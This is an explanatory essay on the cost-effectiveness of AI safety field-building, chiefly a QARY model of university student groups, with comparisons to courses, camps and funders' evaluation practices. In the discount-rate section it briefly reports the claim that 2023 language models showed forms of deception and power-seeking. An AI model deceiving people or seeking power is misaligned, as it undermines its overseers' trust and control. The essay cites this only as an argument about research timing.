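One QARY is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community. The scientist does the work now, at peak productivity, and stays in AI. The research is as relevant to safety as work on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

The modellers used weights to convert other kinds of research into this unit. They counted a professor's year as 10 scientist years and an engineer's or PhD student's year as 0.1. They also weighted research by topic. A year on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system) counted 10 times as much as a year on adversarial robustness, and a year on a topic the Center considers barely relevant to safety counted as zero.

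The expected number of QARYs from one participant is

*s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *t* is the number of years since the programme began. The two constants are *s*, the average weight of the research jobs the person might get, allowing for the chance of getting none, and *a*, their ability. Inside the integral, *h* is the share of a full-time year they spend on research, *r* is the relevance of their topic, *p* is their productivity compared with its peak, *d* is the present value of research done at time *t*, and *q* is the chance that they are still in AI. In words, one multiplies these five quantities together at each moment of the next 60 years, adds up the results, and scales the total by job and ability. The modellers did this twice, with and without the programme, and took the difference as the benefit.

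Their simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, working until year 60. With the programme, they would study adversarial robustness. Without it, they would have the same chance of a research career but would choose a topic with a relevance of zero. All the other factors are 1, so each student produces

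0.02 × (60 − 2) = 1.16 QARYs

with the programme and none without it. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, and 11.6 ÷ 0.2 gives 58 per $1 million. The programme in this example doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist. Its entire benefit comes from changing what they study.

### From 520 to 140

The modellers then replaced these simple assumptions one stage at a time with estimates for each programme. As they did, the student group's result rose and fell by large factors.

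| Stage | QARYs from the group | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and number of participants | 180 | 520 |
| Chances of a research career, and type of job | 170 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 980 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discounting | 50 | 140 |

The first figure is nine times the simple example's 58 because a student group costs less per person. Dividing 180 by 1.16 implies about 155 participants, at roughly $2,300 each instead of $20,000. This counts only students who are new to the group that year, and the modellers expected about three times as many to have meaningful contact with it. Comparing one year's budget with one year's newcomers is reasonable for a group that runs every year, since it counts each member once. But the Harvard and MIT clubs together enrolled fewer than 155 people in their introductory course in autumn 2022,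 so a single club would probably reach 155 newcomers in a year only by counting people who soon dropped out.

At the second stage, the modellers replaced the flat 2 per cent with estimates for a series of steps. A participant has to pursue safety research seriously, for instance through an internship, then perhaps get into a top PhD programme, and finally get a post at a leading research institution. The modellers valued a new PhD graduate at about 0.67 of a scientist on average. The weight of 10 for professors could easily account for most of that, because a 5 per cent chance of a professorship is worth 0.5 by itself. For the student group, the new estimates were close to the original assumption, so its result hardly changed. For undergraduate research stipends, the same stage raised the result from 560 to 2,600 per $1 million.

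The sixfold rise at the third stage comes mostly from research topics. The modellers gave undergraduates in the group an average ability of about 1 and PhD students about 1.5, so ability accounts for at most a factor of 1.5 and topic relevance for at least a factor of four. The same rise would result if each future researcher had a 4 to 6 per cent chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to one 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The modellers also allowed for some students moving away from the most relevant topics after their PhDs.

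The last stage cuts the result by a factor of 20. It accounts for researchers being less productive early in their careers and for some leaving AI, but the discount on future research has an especially large effect. The modellers treated research done a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research done today. That discount alone would cut the 58-year careers in the simple example by the same factor, to the equivalent of 2.9 years.

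### Why PhD students and the discount matter so much

A student group at a research university can recruit current PhD students, who can start safety research within months. An undergraduate about to enter the third year of an American degree would be roughly eight years from finishing a PhD. The table shows the value of an uninterrupted research career in each case, over the model's 60 years and with every other factor set to 1.

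| Yearly discount | Career starting now | Career starting in eight years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 years | 52 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 0.75 years | 6 |
| 30% | 2.8 years | 0.16 years | 17 |

With no discount, who joins hardly matters, but at 20 per cent, a person who can start now is worth six who will start in eight years. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the advantage of current PhD students, because their research counts only a tenth as much as a scientist's until they graduate. But it explains why the last stage divided the student group's result by 20 and the undergraduate programmes' results by about 50. The group ranked first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

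In its introduction to the models, the Center for AI Safety justified the 20 per cent rate by arguing that topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have far more influence than later ones. It suggested, for example, that mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI systems' inner workings, might have 20 per cent more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. It also considered 30 per cent plausible, and said that expecting advanced AI sooner would be a reason for a higher rate. The AI safety field apparently grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, or about 40 per cent a year. If a researcher's influence is inversely proportional to the size of the field, each year's delay at that growth rate reduces that influence by about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4), which is close to the higher figure.

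The opposite view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study, so later work could be worth more. Someone who valued research 20 per cent more with each year of delay would trade a year of research today for less than a quarter of a year's research eight years from now, whereas the Center would want six years' worth. The Center argued that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that work on testing AI systems would carry over to new designs. For a student group, this disagreement matters more than most details of how the group is run, because it determines whether organisers should spend their time on doctoral students or first-years.

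### Compared with other uses of the money

The modellers compared the group with three other student programmes and with paying researchers directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
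| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Atlas Fellowship came last mainly because it cost about $80,000 per participant, calculated as before. Its participants were also the youngest, so the discount reduced its estimated value the most. The modellers left out its aims besides AI safety. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs with the modellers, who therefore leaned towards optimistic guesses. The summer course did badly because the modellers thought it had changed participants' research topics relatively little. The Center had already replaced it with another course it expected to be more cost-effective.

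Stipends were 2.4 times as cost-effective as the group in the model, but this doesn't mean that a funder should move money from clubs to stipends. The stipends went to undergraduates whom someone had already connected with a research opportunity, and a club may have made some of those connections. The modellers acknowledged that they had ignored interactions between programmes. They also compared each programme at only one budget, and there may not be enough suitable undergraduates to spend $350,000 on stipends equally well.

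The comparison with direct funding depends on which scientist is funded and what they work on. The modellers assumed that a funder could find a scientist with 10 times the average ability and move them from an irrelevant topic to trojans. With a scientist of average ability, the year would produce about 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and the group would look eight times as cost-effective as direct funding instead of slightly less. If the scientist had 10 times the average ability but moved to a topic with a relevance of 100, direct funding would beat the group by a factor of 12. Since funders can often choose whom they pay and for what, the group's near-tie with direct funding isn't strong evidence in either direction.

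Programmes for people already working in machine learning scored much higher in the models. The introduction to the models gives 3,300 QARYs per $1 million for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 29,000 for a social event there that cost $5,200. That rate would not hold if millions were spent on social events, and the Center warned that the ranking might change at other budgets. These programmes reach researchers who can change topic immediately, so they too gain from the high discount.

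### What the modellers measured and what they guessed

The costs and numbers of participants were the inputs closest to measurement, since the modellers often based them on recent programmes. The modelled group is a blend of several, so even these figures do not describe a single club. Staff at the Center for AI Safety and people who ran such programmes estimated the members' chances of getting into a PhD programme or a job, their ability, the relevance of their research and everything about their lives without the group. The Center called the inputs "first-pass guesses" and said that most came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", after which the modellers adjusted them to fit together. It had also redefined some inputs after asking practitioners to estimate them.

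The guesses about topics matter most, since the modellers noted that two plausible views of which research is relevant could give results a thousand times apart. In one of their other, milder checks, they made the gap in value between scientists and other researchers about three times larger or smaller. This changed the student group's result by at least a factor of three, probably because of its PhD students. No other change they tried affected any programme as much. But they raised or lowered graduating students' job prospects by only about a third, a small margin for something nobody had measured. The finding that results were "surprisingly stable" therefore gives little reassurance about whether a group's members get research jobs.

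Readers had trouble following the calculations. One asked where the differences in career chances and ability had come from, and which inputs were the Center's opinions and which came from evidence such as participant surveys. The reader also asked whether the Center had changed its own programmes because of the results. Nobody in the thread answered these questions.

Another reader couldn't see how funding a scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. Oliver Z, replying for the project, confirmed that the modellers had multiplied 10 for relevance by 10 for ability. Discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce the resulting 100 to 84. The PhD student's figure is much lower because the model counts a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist and about half as productive as at their career peak. Someone in the thread roughly calculated 12.5 QARYs for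 the five years and attributed the difference from the published 8.7 to rough inputs.

A third reader looked for the ability multiplier in the published code. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and the average ability was also 1 when the reader ran the models. The reader asked where the 10 came from and got no reply. An extra factor of 10 must have been applied somewhere, because a scientist of average ability can't produce more than 10 QARYs in a year of work on trojans. The modellers may have applied it elsewhere in the code, or published different settings from the ones they used for the results. The same doubt applies to the 1.5 multiplier for the group's PhD students. If that multiplier was actually 1, the group's result would fall by up to a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about research topics.

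### Later use

The Center published its code so that others could enter their own numbers, and challenged people who disagreed to propose their own models. There is little sign that anyone, including the Center, developed its model further. A March 2025 copy of the code repository, the Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, shows three commits and no formal releases.

The results helped make the case for supporting AI safety groups. In a December 2023 plan, Covarrubias linked to the model as early evidence that AI safety field-building was particularly cost-effective, but described the model as "pretty simplistic". Covarrubias proposed modelling outreach to professors and graduate students, and thought this would take under two months of part-time work. The proposal was sensible because much of the group's advantage comes from its PhD students. CEA also linked to the Center's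 analysis in April 2024, when it advertised for a second founder for the resulting project.

Holton, who had studied the cost of producing new researchers through AI Safety Camp, a research programme for beginners, assumed that each one cost $30,000 and would contribute 10 discounted QARYs. That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, which Holton thought similar to the result for the Center's summer course. But the course's final figure was 19, and only its figures from earlier stages, 190 and 270, were close to Holton's. The assumed 10 QARYs is also too high for average research, because at the Center's discount even a 60-year career starting today is worth only 4.5. Using 4.5 would lower Holton's estimate to about 150.

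### Why 140 QARYs is not a number of careers

A QARY combines the number of people with the value of their work and when they do it, so we can't work out how many new researchers $350,000 buys by dividing the group's 50 QARYs by a 40-year career, which would give about one and a quarter. Suppose that all 50 QARYs came from extra scientists of average ability who start in eight years and would otherwise have left research. If we ignore productivity and drop-out, the number of scientists depends only on what they study.

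| Relevance of their topic | QARYs per extra scientist | Extra scientists | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 66 | $5,300 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7 | $53,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.7 | $530,000 |

The same result is therefore compatible with costs per career that differ by a factor of 100. It is also compatible with no extra careers, if the group only persuades people who were going to be researchers anyway to choose safer topics, as in the simple example. The unit also leaves out some career changes, because the Center values only research. A member who becomes a policy adviser adds nothing, and neither do grantmakers such as Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer.

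To work out a cost per career change, one would have to go back to the inputs. The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* is a spreadsheet with separate tabs for the inputs and for the values that the modellers calculated from them. Four kinds of entry matter for the student group:

- the number of new undergraduates and PhD students
- their chances of pursuing safety research seriously and of entering a PhD programme, with and without the group
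- their chances of getting each type of research job, with and without a PhD
- the share who would work on safety topics, with and without the group

The last of these has to be a share of people, because readers can't work out the number of careers from averages alone. An average relevance of 10 could mean that everyone studies trojans, or that one person in ten studies something with a relevance of 100 and the other nine do nothing useful for safety.

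Suppose, for illustration, that the 155 newcomers are 130 undergraduates and 25 PhD students. If the group raises the undergraduates' chance of a full-time safety research job from 2 to 4 per cent and the PhD students' chance from 10 to 20 per cent, it adds 2.6 + 2.5 = 5.1 people, at a cost of about $69,000 each. PhD students would then account for about half of the career changes, despite being only a sixth of the newcomers.

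## What a career change costs and how funders have used the evidence

In 2022, two people at EA Cambridge, an effective altruism organisation, ran an AI alignment course. They kept better records of participants' careers than any student club has published. They offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. They judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 (5 per cent) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed the participants, searched for each one online, and counted 123 working roughly full-time in the field.

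The number had therefore risen by 105, and the course had cost

342 × £440 = £150,480,

or about £1,400 per new entrant. But the organisers thought that only 20 of the 105 would not have been in the field without the course. Those 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. Dividing by 20 instead of 105 gives about £7,500 (roughly $9,500) per counterfactual entrant. The other 85 had already wanted to join the field, and the organisers credit the course with getting them there sooner and making them more useful.

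The counts are less exact than they look. The organisers give the later share as 37 per cent, but 123 of 342 is 36 per cent. They also say in one place that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in the field, but count all 20 in another. If "most" means 11, the cost per counterfactual entrant is almost £14,000. On the other hand, they count none of the 85, although people with tentative plans often drop them. If one in ten of the 85 would otherwise have dropped their plans, the cost falls to about £5,300.

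All these figures depend on guesses about what the participants would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, so an applicant with no career plans in January 2022 could easily have become interested in AI safety by 2024 anyway. The organisers published no comparison with the 108 applicants who did not get places, though they could have looked them up as they did the participants. They also admit that in 2022 they didn't know who came to the sessions, so some of the 123 may have attended very few.

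The organisers don't list what the £440 covered. If it left out the roughly four months of staff time spent on applications and logistics, adding that time at an assumed £5,000 a month would raise the total by only 13 per cent. Later training costs more. Ten weeks at MATS, at the rates it offered for autumn 2026, come to about $30,000 in stipend and computing, three times the course's £7,500 per counterfactual entrant. The £7,500 also isn't what a university group spends per recruit, because the course was open to people well beyond Cambridge's student body and its participants had all chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, whereas a club also has to find students who have never heard of the subject.

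### Similar programmes, different units

There is a more thorough estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced 101 people who had attended three of the camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that began there. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (8 per cent of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. They were 70 per cent confident that 5 to 10 per cent of future participants would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

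The camp expected about 100 participants a year and proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. The other two pairings give $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin also report a much lower rate of 1.6 per cent, which assumes that the camp was pivotal only for the four of 24 survey respondents who said it was. At that rate, each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

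The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research and could comment on it before publication. The firm's directors had attended the camp, and the assessment presents one of them as a typical researcher the camp had produced. The assessors still published the 1.6 per cent figure, which is some evidence that these ties did not lead them to hide unwelcome results.

Impact Academy spent $229,726 on Future Academy, or about $10,000 for each of the 22.8 points of expected career contribution that it credited to the programme. Someone who is still looking for a first full-time job in a priority field, but is on track for senior work, scores 10 points. Taking one person from zero to 10 entirely through the programme would therefore cost about $100,000.

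The oldest figures are costs per change of career plan. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) put the organisation's cost at £3,500 per significant plan change. Most of the people who had changed their plans had attended Oxford, Cambridge or an Ivy League university, so this is the closest estimate of the cost for students at selective universities. It includes the donations staff could have made if they had taken well-paid jobs instead, which exceeded the organisation's spending. 80,000 Hours (2016) later reported a cost of £470 per plan change in spending alone, or about £1,000 with a rough allowance for what staff could have done instead.

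| Programme | What counts as one unit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 alignment course | A person newly working in AI safety, for whatever reason | £1,400 |
| 2022 alignment course | A person who would not otherwise be in the field, in the organisers' judgement | £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | A new researcher who would not otherwise have joined | $12,000 to $30,000 |
| Future Academy | One point of expected career contribution (a promising job-seeker scores 10) | $10,000 |
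| 80,000 Hours, to 2013 | A significant change of career plan | £3,500 |
| 80,000 Hours, to 2016 | A change of career plan | £470 or £1,000 |

Ranking these programmes by cost would be a mistake because they count different things. The cheapest unit is a career plan, which may never lead to a job, and the Future Academy figure would be ten times higher if a unit were defined as 10 points. The alignment course and the camp are the most comparable, since both estimates count people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. But the course counts policy staff and anyone else whose work is motivated by AI safety, while the camp counts only people who have published.

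### No price for a student group

No university group appears to have published a cost per career change. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such figures at 17 training and talent programmes, including Kairos and its Pathfinder Fellowship for club organisers. Thomas-Walters found that only one had published a full cost per outcome, two had given the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had published a comparison group.

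In *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program and 80,000 Hours' 1-on-1 program*, Grilo (2024) asked for cost and outcome data from city and university groups. Cian Mullarkey, who worked on evaluation at CEA, replied that groups probably track outcomes better than the work they put in. Organisers usually hear when a member does something impressive, and there are few such stories to remember, whereas recording hours takes planning. Without such data, Grilo could only estimate that CEA's introductory online course produced 1.3 attendances per hour of work, adjusted for participants' satisfaction, which doesn't measure how many participants changed careers.

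In October 2024, CEA announced that it had greatly expanded its internal evaluation of university groups, to about 0.3 of a full-time post. A reader asked how much the team spent in total, so that donors could judge its cost-effectiveness and the community could debate its focus on elite universities. CEA replied that its largest expenses were staff and group funding. It later apologised for the delay, but did not give a total in that discussion.

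CEA has since published more about results at the ten universities it chose for intensive support. It counted 84 highly engaged members there in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, and 235 graduates of introductory courses, up from 113. (Its table gives the first increase as 233 per cent, but the correct figure is 133 per cent.) *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) set targets for 2026–27 that add up, across all ten groups, to at least 80 newly committed people and 500 course graduates a year. The groups are therefore near the first target, if highly engaged members are a fair substitute for people taking significant action, and less than halfway to the second. A new member of staff said in early 2026 that measuring changes in careers and donations was a top priority.

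### The next career change may cost more

Even a reliable cost per career change would be an average over everyone a programme had reached. A funder deciding whether to expand a programme needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more career change.

The average cost per extra entrant can be very different from the cost of adding one more. By the organisers' count, about 6 per cent of the people offered places on the 2022 course entered the field because of it. Suppose the organisers had added 100 places at the same £440 each, filled them with less interested applicants, and gained only one more such entrant. That entrant would have cost £44,000, but the average over all 442 people would have risen only from £7,500 to £9,300 per entrant. A funder watching the average would hardly have noticed how expensive the expansion was.

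Marginal cost can also be below the average. A club that already has an office and a good organiser can admit another student for little more than the cost of food. The organisers of the alignment course have since automated most of its administration, which should have made each extra place cheaper. Grilo guessed that the marginal return on the two programmes was half the average, because that is halfway between a marginal return of zero and one equal to the average. Nobody has measured the marginal return for student groups. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought that, even among grants worth making, the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

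### Is a career change worth $750,000?

Some people in effective altruism think that these differences in cost hardly matter, because a career is worth so much more than any of the prices in the table. In one online debate about CEA's spending, a participant defended paying $5,000 for a group's dinners if they had even a 2 per cent chance of causing one extra career change. The participant divided the credit equally between CEA, the organisers and the student, which gives

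$5,000 ÷ (0.02 × ⅓) = $750,000

per career change. This, they thought, was still clearly a good price at top universities, because the average person from one would do more than $750,000 worth of good each year. The figure is therefore the price implied by a pessimistic example, and the same participant expected dinners to do far better than 2 per cent. For a decision about whether to pay for the dinners, dividing the credit by three is also questionable. If the student would change career only because of the dinners, the price is $250,000.

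Another participant replied that the value of something only determines whether to buy it, not how much to pay. A gallon of water might keep someone alive for two days while they did $4,000 worth of good, but it would be absurd to pay $4,000 for it when a shop sells it for almost nothing. They pointed to reports that American employers spend about $6,100 to hire a student and $15,000 to hire an executive. Ten executive hires over a career would cost $150,000, so a career change might cost much less than $750,000. The comparison is loose because employers usually hire people who have already chosen their field.

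The first participant accepted part of this. They argued that no single price buys unlimited talent, so a funder should use up the cheap opportunities and then move on to more expensive ones, up to the full value of a career change. But it should not give a group $100,000 for dinners that would work just as well for $5,000. The two positions are compatible, and both require funders to know what each opportunity costs. The first participant also acknowledged a bigger problem, that the career change would often have happened anyway, only later. A separate reply to the estimate warned that spending that looks wasteful can put off students who are just learning the movement's principles.

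Some estimates of a career's value are so high that they would justify almost any grant. *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups create value* (2022), the critique by four community builders, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that a person in a high-impact role can generate millions of dollars of value a year, and a figure of tens of millions from CEA's director at the time. If a career is worth $10 million, a $550,000 grant breaks even if it has a 5.5 per cent chance of causing one career change, and no alumni count or survey could be precise enough to rule out a chance that small.

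The value of recruiting a researcher also depends on who pays them afterwards. Holton and Yagudin compared spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher with spending $80,000 to support an existing one for a year. The funder gets the new researcher's later work for free if a university or company employs them, but if the same funder supports them for five years, it pays another $400,000 and recruitment is about a tenth of the total. New researchers are also worth less when there are plenty of them, and Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field was now shortest of generalists who can start and run projects, so a club that produces them may be worth more than one that produces more junior researchers.

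### What the funder paid for

The clubs at Harvard and MIT received much more money than an ordinary student society. Open Philanthropy supported them through a local nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a late-2023 grant of $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.) Open Philanthropy also recommended $151,678 to lease an office for the Harvard club. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a further $1,170,000 for the two clubs' running costs, and $387,741 for outreach and courses that included support for them.

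Without the last grant, which also had other purposes, the total is about $1.87 million. To match AI Safety Camp's headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, the two clubs would have had to add about 60 to 160 researchers to the field. At $750,000 per career change, three would be enough. The clubs' published records name employers but don't count alumni, so they aren't enough to establish whether the clubs added even three.

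Open Philanthropy still considered student groups extremely impactful when it handed most of its AI safety groups over to Kairos in 2025. It thought organisers would benefit from more active support than it had given them, and it had wanted for some time to move its small grants programmes elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving's $50 million grant funds all of Kairos's work, not just its support for student groups. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and plans to start more groups at top universities, pay regional organisers who each look after several groups, and let organisers spend time with other clubs. Pathfinder had already grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. If a career change is worth $750,000, the grant needs to cause 67 to justify its cost, slightly fewer than the 80 or so former participants Kairos had already found in full-time jobs. At $30,000 each,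 it would need to cause almost 1,700, which is more people than the 2025 head count found in the whole field. This is a reason to doubt that a small programme's average cost can hold at this scale.

### Why the funder evaluated less

Partly because of the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building team began spending less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them. Zabel (2022) explained in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the survey and some unpublished analysis suggested earlier grants were mostly bringing in promising people at reasonable rates. Enough people doing valued work had credited the funded projects, sometimes without being prompted. The team also knew its grantees better and expected to learn much less from a fifth evaluation than from the first. Its commitments rose from about $17 million in 2019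 to $60 million in 2021.

Money had also become easier to find than good people. The team began to prefer "time-effectiveness" to cost-effectiveness, meaning it would spend more money to save staff and grantees time. Suppose one programme produces a career change for $50,000 and 200 hours of skilled work, and another for $100,000 and 50 hours. The second is better if an hour is worth more than about $333. A shortage of staff still affects these decisions. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but have very few advisers to find and check opportunities.

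A funder can sensibly stop evaluating a grant if no likely result would change the decision. Whether student groups had reached that point depends on how much the survey had shown. It covered only success stories, so it can't give a recruitment rate on its own, though the unpublished analysis may have supplied one. Zabel thought the team had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long, but she also worried that the team would start to favour projects with impressive figures over better ones that were harder to measure. Both concerns would make a funder reluctant to demand a cost per career change from every club.

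Another team at the same funder does compare programmes in roughly those terms. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a request for proposals that led to about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations. The team judged the most common kind, career advice and fellowship programmes in countries such as Sweden and France, by how many moves into high-impact careers each would produce for its budget. It did not publish the resulting costs per move. Its models predicted about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, a figure it calls early and uncertain. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results. Most of the programmes were not student groups, but the method would work for student groups that kept the necessary records.

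### A survey cited for new groups

In 2026, Chin and Rodskog's AI Safety Seeding Initiative cited the funder's 2023 survey to justify starting groups at American universities that have none. It correctly reported that involvement in a university group was the most common career influence in the survey. Only a quarter of respondents named a group among their four main influences, however, so the finding does not mean that most people in the field came through one. Most of those respondents probably had effective altruism groups in mind, while the project is starting AI safety groups.

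The survey also covers only groups that already existed, so it gives an average for those groups, while the case for the project depends on how additional groups would perform. Most existing groups were started by an unusually determined student. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative is looking for capable students who have never considered starting a group or have been put off by the work, and it offers to do some of the organising for them. Groups that need this help may be weaker than those that started without it, or they may be just as good if the main obstacle was that nobody had asked. The project's 36 priority institutions range from Duke and Pennsylvania to small colleges such as Pomona and Grinnell, and the survey's published results don't show how groups at such places perform.

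A better argument for the project is that initial funding at a university with no group may achieve more than additional funding at Harvard. Even Joris, the head of CEA's university groups team, wrote that most of the talented people the movement wants are not at the few institutions it calls top universities. But the same reasoning could favour an online course, which reaches students at all 36 universities without a founder at each.

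Repeated citation can make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because a document that repeats a claim adds no new observations. Coefficient Giving ran the survey and funds Kairos, which funds the project that cites the survey. The project's claim that the clubs at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley are among the field's strongest sources of talent comes from organisers of similar clubs. These ties don't make the claims false.

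### The funder as judge of its own grants

Coefficient Giving funds capacity building, chose whom to survey about it, sorted the answers and decides which results to publish. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay Bergal wrote partly to persuade more people to work in the area. A funder has some reason to be accurate, since it wastes its own money if it is wrong, while a grantee loses money by reporting failure. A funder can also see confidential information that outsiders can't. But the staff who recommended a grant have their own judgement to defend, and many of the people they survey hope to receive grants.

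Thomas-Walters's audit led to an argument about whether this arrangement is good enough. Thomas-Walters observed that AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, while Kairos had raised $50 million on a retrospective that Kairos itself called shallow. A commenter from MATS replied that the camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had no such need. The commenter added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them, and had probably done the same for other large grantees. If so, the funder may have considered much more than the retrospective when it made its decision on Kairos, but outsiders cannot check.

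The commenter also doubted that independent evaluators would do better, because judging AI safety work takes expertise that is scarce even among funders. Another participant answered that knowing what is good for AI safety and knowing how to measure a programme's effect are different skills. The second skill matters more for finding out whether a club changes careers. An evaluator can test whether people just above a club's admission cut-off are more likely to work in the field than people just below it, without having a view on which research agenda will succeed.

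Thomas-Walters proposed that kind of study, using the application scores programmes already hold and checking who works full-time in AI safety 18 months after the decision. Single programmes are too small, so several would have to pool their data and obtain applicants' consent or find another lawful basis for using it. One reader liked the design but pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and share only flattering results. An outside evaluator would prevent this by announcing the method in advance and collecting every programme's data before seeing any results. The commenter from MATS supported creating an independent evaluator for AI safety, similar to GiveWell, and said they would fund one if not for the conflict of interest.
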